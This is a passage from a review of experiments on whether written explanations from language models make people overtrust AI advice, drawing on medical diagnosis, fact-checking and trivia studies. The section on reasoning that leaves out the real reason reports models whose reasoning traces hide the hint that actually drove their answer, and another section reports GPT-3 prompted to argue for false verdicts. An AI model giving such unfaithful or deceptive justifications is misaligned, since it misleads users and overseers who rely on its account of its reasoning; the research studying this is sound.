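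## Whether explanations written by language models persuade more

A heat map only shows a dermatologist where to look on a mole, but a language model can write that the black dots at the edge are irregular and that irregular dots are typical of melanoma. She can follow that argument without training in AI, and it sounds like something a colleague might say. These are good reasons to expect written explanations to cause more overtrust than heat maps and feature scores, but most experiments have tested only one kind or the other.

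### Text and heat maps compared

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers told them that each set came from a different AI, but the same classifier made all the suggestions, and it was right on 70% of the X-rays.

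Instead of using a general chatbot, Kayser and colleagues trained a model on real radiology reports, so it wrote in the style of a radiologist. It wrote each explanation after receiving the classifier's finding.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Across all cases, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

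Text explanations seem to have encouraged people to agree with the AI even when the explanations were poor. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did 6.6 points better with text than with heat maps, apparently because poor text made them doubt the AI less than poor heat maps did. That doubt was useful when the AI was wrong. In signal detection terms, text lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer more than it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

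Participants also trusted the AI more when its explanations were written. They judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. On average, they ranked the version with text alone as the best of the four and the version with heat maps alone as the worst, below the version with no explanation.

The experiment is weaker evidence that text is worse than no explanation. Kayser and colleagues report a significant difference between text and the bare suggestion only when the suggestion was wrong but its explanation contained comparatively much correct information. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they read the text. In other cases, the gap between text and heat maps may be partly because heat maps helped people notice mistakes. Several differences were only just significant. The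 harm disappeared when people saw text and a heat map together, perhaps because they could check whether the words matched the highlighted area.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what those explanations do. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of answers that people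 agreed with:

| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers shown alone more often than with right ones shown alone, because most people get these questions wrong. Explanations raised agreement by about nine percentage points when the AI was right and about seven when it was wrong, averaged over answers with and without sources. This is some of the clearest evidence that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the AI is right, although the questions were unusually hard.

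In the conditions without sources, the acceptance rates imply that explanations lowered acceptance bias from −0.61 to −0.86 and raised discrimination from −0.33 to −0.17. With explanations, people were still slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. In ordinary use, people who don't ask further questions lose a chance to discover the mistake.

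Sources had a better effect than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those who had no links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources may not be.

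Some of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three of the 12 questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

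Links take effort to follow, so in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence next to the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage certainty, and people could open the two documents it had used. One group saw only this, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third also read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

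People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they read an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they read about the model's uncertainty and 35.5% when they read neither. These differences were not significant. But both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Of those who read neither, 83% opened all of it, compared with 57% of those who read explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who read about uncertainty. As in the nurse-scheduling experiment, people checked less without accepting more of the AI's advice.

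Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that it prevented overreliance. Participants could also reject a verdict by asking for more research, without finding the right answer themselves. And each group judged fewer than 300 wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a rise in overreliance of several points.

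### What makes text convincing

Written explanations, unlike heat maps, can be any length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to use a language model's explanations to estimate the probability that its answers were right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions from fields such as science, and most participants didn't know enough to answer the multiple-choice ones alone.

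The researchers first recorded the model's answer, then prompted it again to explain that answer. In one experiment, they asked for explanations of three lengths. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, even though the answer and its accuracy had not changed.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Part of this overestimate may have been reasonable, because participants may have expected an ordinary mix of questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how confident people would have been with the answer alone.

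Unlike most heat maps, text can express doubt. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When they matched the wording of the explanations to that confidence, with more doubtful wording when confidence was low, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old, but the method would work with any model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

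Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for other features that make people choose one explanation over another. They ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. For one type of question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, then gave a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer.

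The features that attracted players were mostly superficial. The presence of quotations in an explanation predicted the team's choice with 70% accuracy, and the similarity of its wording to the question's predicted it with 66%. The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Only one feature, whether the explanation referred to specific evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both the team's choice and a right answer. However, a language model scored understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher scores to explanations whose answers it identified as right.

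The players' preference for quotations did them little harm. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right answer from an AI 3.9% of the time. They had to answer before getting AI help, as in many experiments on cognitive forcing, and usually had better evidence than the explanations. When they revised an answer with AI help, they followed agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, relied on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and relied on explanations in only 4.4%. The results therefore show which features people like, but not that those features cause overreliance.

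### Arguments for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations that argued for something false. 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 to complete sentences such as "This is false because...", whether or not the headline was false.

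A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Explanations therefore made the AI's errors more persuasive, but the verdict accounted for more than two-thirds of the change in belief. Explanations whose conclusions did not follow from their premises were less convincing, so people paid some attention to the reasoning. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled.

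Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. The false arguments were not necessarily better, because the study measured how far people moved on the scale, and someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to move when an honest explanation supports her view. A false explanation pushes her the other way, where there is more room. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They had also selected the explanations for quality, so GPT-3's average output might have persuaded fewer people.

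Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, likewise found that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations. This can happen even when an AI doesn't intend to deceive. A language model that gives a wrong answer by mistake and then justifies it is still arguing for something false, and training on human approval can make such arguments more convincing.

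Language models can argue against an answer as easily as for it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve problems with an AI's advice and report their trust in it after each one. When trust was high, the system gave reasons why its advice might be wrong, and when trust was low, it gave reasons in favour. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. However, participants learned the right answer after every problem, which many users never do. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, but their estimates weren't accurate enough, so a real system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

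### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

Long written reasoning gives readers more to check than a heat map does, and they may use it to find mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added a detail that was not in the picture or description.

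Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The researchers also varied the verdict, which they counted as right if it matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust | Trust when verdict right | Trust when verdict wrong |
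|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Step left out | 39% | 2.86 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Readers noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed most omissions, which are harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to see. Some readers may also have filled in the missing step themselves and seen nothing wrong.

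Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust depends on whether they agree with the verdict, and the table supports this. When the reasoning was sound, trust was about 2.5 points lower for a wrong verdict than for a right one, while the worst flaw lowered average trust by only one point. People trusted a system more when it invented a detail but reached the right verdict than when it reasoned soundly but reached the wrong one. Across all responses, trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82. Much of this is sensible, because someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has a good reason not to trust the system with similar cases.

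The results count against the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that people equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws" in the reasoning. Every kind of flaw, including omissions, significantly lowered trust. When the verdict was right, trust fell by 0.7 points for a missing step and by about 1.4 for a contradiction or an invented detail. Readers evidently care about reasoning when they notice a flaw in it.

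The danger is in flaws that readers don't notice. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who didn't report one gave 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning. People chose how closely to read, so this comparison can't show that missing an error caused the higher trust. Some may have disliked the verdict first and then looked for a mistake.

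Confident wording made errors harder to notice. Readers reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt" and 50.4% of the time when it used words like "might" and "perhaps". Their trust ratings hardly differed between the two wordings.

The experiment probably understates how many errors people miss in ordinary use, because all participants were asked to look for errors before they rated their trust. It also had no group that saw the verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning raised trust. The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues did include such a group. Compared with that group, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones.

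### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Careful reading can expose a contradiction, but it can't reveal that the model reached its answer in some other way.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' reasoning traces include what influenced their answers. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. The share of traces that did was often below one in five. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for their answers.

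Suppose a family doctor sends a dermatologist a photograph of a mole with a note saying "probably melanoma". The AI copies the diagnosis from the note, but its reasoning trace mentions only black dots and irregular edges. The dermatologist would then overestimate how much the AI's answer adds, because she seems to have two independent opinions in favour of melanoma. Reading the trace carefully would not correct her, since every statement in it may be true of the mole.

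An unfaithful trace doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since the hint the model followed may be right. But a user who has learned to watch for contradictions may trust such a trace more, because it contains none.

Chen, Benton and colleagues measured these rates in models from early 2025. Developers have since changed both the models and their training, so the rates may be too high or too low for current systems. Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that missing steps were the most common error. However, a model could write out every step of a good argument that played no part in producing its answer, and their study measured flaws in the written argument, not how often it leaves out what produced the answer.

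A second AI could check the trace for the user, but it misses similar errors. When Park and colleagues asked the same six models to find the planted errors, they detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. Prompting a model to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. To find out whether a diagnosis came from the family doctor's note, the dermatologist would do better to run the AI again without it and see whether the answer changed.

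## Whether expertise protects against persuasive explanations

When an AI explains that a mole is probably a melanoma because of the black dots at its edge, a dermatologist can check that reason against the thousands of moles she has examined. Her patient, reading the same explanation on a phone, can see the dots but doesn't know how often harmless moles have them. Many people are now in the patient's position. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people used AI for health advice.

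Some experiments suggest that training helps people resist a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. But researchers have usually given experts and lay people different tasks, and experts have sometimes readily followed wrong advice.

### Lay people judging moles

The main evidence comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a paper that *Nature Medicine* published in its final form in August 2026. They tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, the general doctors whom patients usually see first. Each person judged 12 photographs of skin with help from an AI, which presented its diagnosis in one of four formats:

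- the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, with no explanation
- a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could process images

The researchers' own classifier made every diagnosis. GPT-4V only wrote the case for it, whether it was right or wrong.

The lay people had a short lesson on the signs of melanoma, then decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on exactly ten of each person's 12 photographs. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed in each format:

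| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, any change in accuracy was also a change in agreement with the AI. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation than when they saw the diagnosis alone, whether the AI was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. This fits the view that explanations raise trust indiscriminately. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

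Even poor written explanations were persuasive. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was rated low, text improved people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did and 9.2 points more than similar photographs did. Kayser and colleagues had found much the same among doctors reading chest X-rays.

GPT-4V seldom invented signs of disease, but more often pointed to signs that were only partly present or hard to see. When the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry was one of the warning signs in the lesson, so a participant who checked the photograph could easily have found the explanation convincing. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and newer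 models may write differently.

### The break-even accuracy

Compared with the diagnosis alone, a written explanation gained people 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost them 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, the explanation therefore changes overall accuracy by

$$4.8q - 6.5(1-q)$$

The gains and losses cancel out when

$$q = \frac{6.5}{4.8 + 6.5} \approx 0.575$$

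On these figures, written explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57.5% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83.3% of the time, and at that rate the formula gives an advantage of 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9 points. This matches the observed gap between written explanations (+7.7) and the diagnosis alone (+4.8), which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the formula would hold for a different AI.

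The same calculation gives the accuracy the AI needs to be worth using. People who saw only its diagnosis gained 8.6 points when it was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right about 63% of the time to leave them better off than working alone. With written explanations, the figure is about 61%. If the AI were wrong often enough for its explanations to lower people's accuracy, its diagnoses alone would already leave them less accurate than working without it.

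However, the gains and losses may change with the AI's accuracy. People might notice a less accurate AI's mistakes and follow it less, as they did with the worst tweet classifier, or they might fail to notice, as with the system that predicted strokes at random. Xu and colleagues tested only one level of accuracy, so we can't tell from their data which would happen.

The estimate is also rough. After adjustment for differences between participants, the estimated extra loss from written explanations is 4.8 points rather than 6.5, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 9.3. If the gain stays at 4.8 points, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%.

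The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Across the four formats, the AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. An explanation that prevented ten false alarms but caused one missed melanoma would raise accuracy and might still do harm.

### Primary care physicians

The physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph, and they could list up to three possibilities. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong diagnoses had almost no effect on their accuracy in any format.

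Physicians' accuracy rose least with written explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone, though this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations did give physicians a better sense of when they were right, as the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. For lay people, written explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong.

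In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the contrast between physicians and lay people to how they use an explanation. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

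This account is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it because they had few right answers to begin with. Each format had about 38 physicians, who saw roughly 95 wrong AI diagnoses in total. If they were right on 11.5% of those cases before seeing the AI's diagnosis, they had only about 11 right answers to abandon. A physician could also have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, which would leave her accuracy unchanged. In the mole task, by contrast, anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

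Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, those who got no case right when the AI was wrong, was 6.7 percentage points higher among students, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 13.0. More expertise in skin disease was also linked to less deference.

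This is better evidence that expertise helps, but the measure of deference partly reflects knowledge. If two people ignore the AI completely, the one who knows less about skin disease is more likely to get every case wrong that the AI got wrong, so the researchers are more likely to classify her as deferential. The published test also compares overall deference, so it doesn't show how much more the written explanations swayed students.

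The same problem affects the finding that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Deferential lay people scored 65.8% before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. But the AI misdiagnosed only two of the photographs each person saw. Someone who gets 70% of such photographs right without help will get both of those two wrong about 9% of the time. She will then count as deferential without having deferred, and the two mistakes will also lower her initial score.

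### Advice before or after a first judgement

Half of the participants in each group judged a photograph before seeing the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, with a gap of half a point for lay people and two points for physicians.

Seeing the advice first may still have made people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who were deferential averaged 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance. But each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people.

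According to the paper's abstract, both groups did worse when the AI was wrong if they had seen its advice first. Since overall accuracy was about the same, they must have done slightly better when it was right, so the order changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on the total. A hospital that wants doctors to catch the AI's errors would still have a reason to make them record their own diagnosis before seeing its advice.

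Xu and colleagues overstate their result when they call it "clear evidence" for that policy. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of clinicians using AI, found one study that had tested the order of advice, and its clinicians performed better overall when the AI's recommendation came first. The dermatology experiment may also understate the risk in ordinary use, because everyone who saw the advice first had to look at the photograph again without it, which a busy doctor may not do.

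### Experienced clinicians in other experiments

Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for experts. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that compared how experts and novices acted on an AI's advice. Four found that experts agreed with the advice less often, and seven found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which is more direct evidence about overtrust. The ten studies of clinicians' trust that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed had similarly mixed results.

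The melanoma experiment suggests that experience affects how much clinicians gain from an explanation. Chanda and colleagues found that explanations most helped clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy, the examination of magnified skin. Clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with the AI's answer alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. The overall correlation between experience and benefit was only 0.2, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.37.

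Experience did not make the clinicians' trust especially discerning. Explanations raised their trust overall, but they trusted the system about equally whether it displayed high certainty in a diagnosis (6.95 out of 10) or low certainty (6.96). When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, she tended to trust it more if it gave the same reasons she had given earlier (a correlation of 0.23). Experts may therefore find an explanation most convincing when it resembles their own reasoning, which would not protect them if they and the AI made the same mistake.

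### Radiologists and lists of alternatives

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

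Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion. Radiologists agreed with 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning. With little or no explanation, they agreed with 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was otherwise correct. The reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject mistakes, but it doesn't seem to have made the mistakes much more persuasive either.

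Some of the gain in accuracy came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a diagnosis with little explanation. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this also removed the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most.

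The lists of alternatives had a much worse effect. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63.3% of the time if its explanation was otherwise correct and 80.0% of the time if it wasn't. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first answer may be wrong. Two-sided explanations also seemed to make people more cautious in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it.

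Alternatively, the lists may have contained more believable mistakes. GPT-4's first choice was right on only 65% of the cases in this format, so radiologists who saw lists were shown wrong answers on some cases that the other formats got right. Even so, the result shows that doctors with over a decade of experience can adopt an AI's wrong answer most of the time.

### Biased and unsafe advice

In another experiment, heat maps showed clinicians that an AI had an obviously bad reason for its assessment, but this did not help them much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients couldn't breathe properly. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw each patient's symptoms, test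 results and chest X-ray. For some patients, they also saw an AI's assessment, with or without a heat map.

Some of the assessments came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to ignore the model.

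Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps seem to have reduced the harm by about two points, but the plausible range runs from an increase of 2.7 points to a reduction of 7.2 points. Unbiased models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

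The experiment produced no evidence that heat maps made the biased models more persuasive. Most of the damage came from the predictions, and medical training did not enable clinicians to undo it, even when the evidence of bias was on the screen. The doctors in the insulin test did respond to nonsensical reasons, but those were spelled out in a list. Clinicians who saw heat maps had to work out for themselves why bones would affect a model's prediction.

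Doctors may also reject bad advice without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes dangerous, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their prescription.

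Physicians looked at the AI's screen significantly more when its recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

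The physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe than when it was safe, although their fluid doses were not. This fits Xu's idea that clinicians check an AI's answer against what they already know. If they do, expertise protects them partly by making the explanation unnecessary. But every physician saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved or worsened their decisions.

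*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's answers raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The neurosurgeons were right much more often than the primary care physicians, but heat maps still added little.

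### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

A clinician needs to know about both medicine and AI to judge a heat map like the ones on the X-rays. She has to know that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, that a highlighted area is one that influenced the prediction, and that a model can learn to use irrelevant features. Jabbour makes a similar point in the University of Michigan article, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

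Professional experience with AI doesn't guarantee that someone will interpret explanations correctly. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists used two tools for understanding models, SHAP and a tool that builds models meant to be readable. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

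The data scientists overtrusted the explanation tool, whereas a patient overtrusts the diagnosis. The first can lead to the second, since a data scientist who misreads a chart may approve a faulty model that doctors then use. The research doesn't show that the data scientists would have judged the models better without the tools. Kaur (2024) notes that several other studies have found that both lay users and people who work with machine learning overtrust and misuse such tools.

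Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough either. In the few relevant studies that Jackson and colleagues found, lessons about AI did not change clinicians' trust in it, and knowing more about AI either made no difference to their decisions or was associated with worse ones. In one study, clinicians who were more familiar with AI also rated it as more useful, so familiarity may increase confidence in AI as well as understanding of it.

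The students who noticed that the wolf classifier relied on snow knew about both AI and the subject of the pictures. They had studied machine learning, and anyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. When a medical AI's output comes with a written explanation, readers need less knowledge of AI to follow it, but they still need to know medicine to judge it.

### What would settle the question

A fairer test would give lay people, students, general doctors and dermatologists the same photographs and the same right and wrong diagnoses, and randomly decide who sees explanations. The choice of cases strongly affects scores. Working alone, the lay people in the dermatology experiment scored slightly higher than the clinicians in the first melanoma experiment, but the two groups saw different kinds of images, so this doesn't show that lay people are better at diagnosing melanoma.

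Researchers should use cases that every group diagnoses correctly fairly often, so that everyone starts with some correct diagnoses that the AI's advice could change. They should record each person's diagnosis before and after the advice, and count every switch to a wrong diagnosis, including switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. They could show a random half of the participants the advice before asking for any diagnosis, to measure the effect of the order.

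Such an experiment would need many experts. Suppose explanations make lay people five percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and have no effect on dermatologists. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 3,100 judgements of wrong answers from each of four groups: lay people and dermatologists, with and without explanations. If each person judged ten wrong answers, the experiment would need about 620 dermatologists. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 155.

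The test should also distinguish general expertise from the ability to judge a particular case. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, a dermatologist should resist a wrong explanation of a mole she can diagnose confidently, but may be no harder to persuade than her patient when she is unsure of the diagnosis. Researchers could check this by comparing how explanations affect dermatologists on cases they usually get right without help and on cases where they disagree. They could also teach a random half of each group how the explanations work and how models go wrong, which would show whether knowledge of AI gives any protection beyond knowledge of dermatology.
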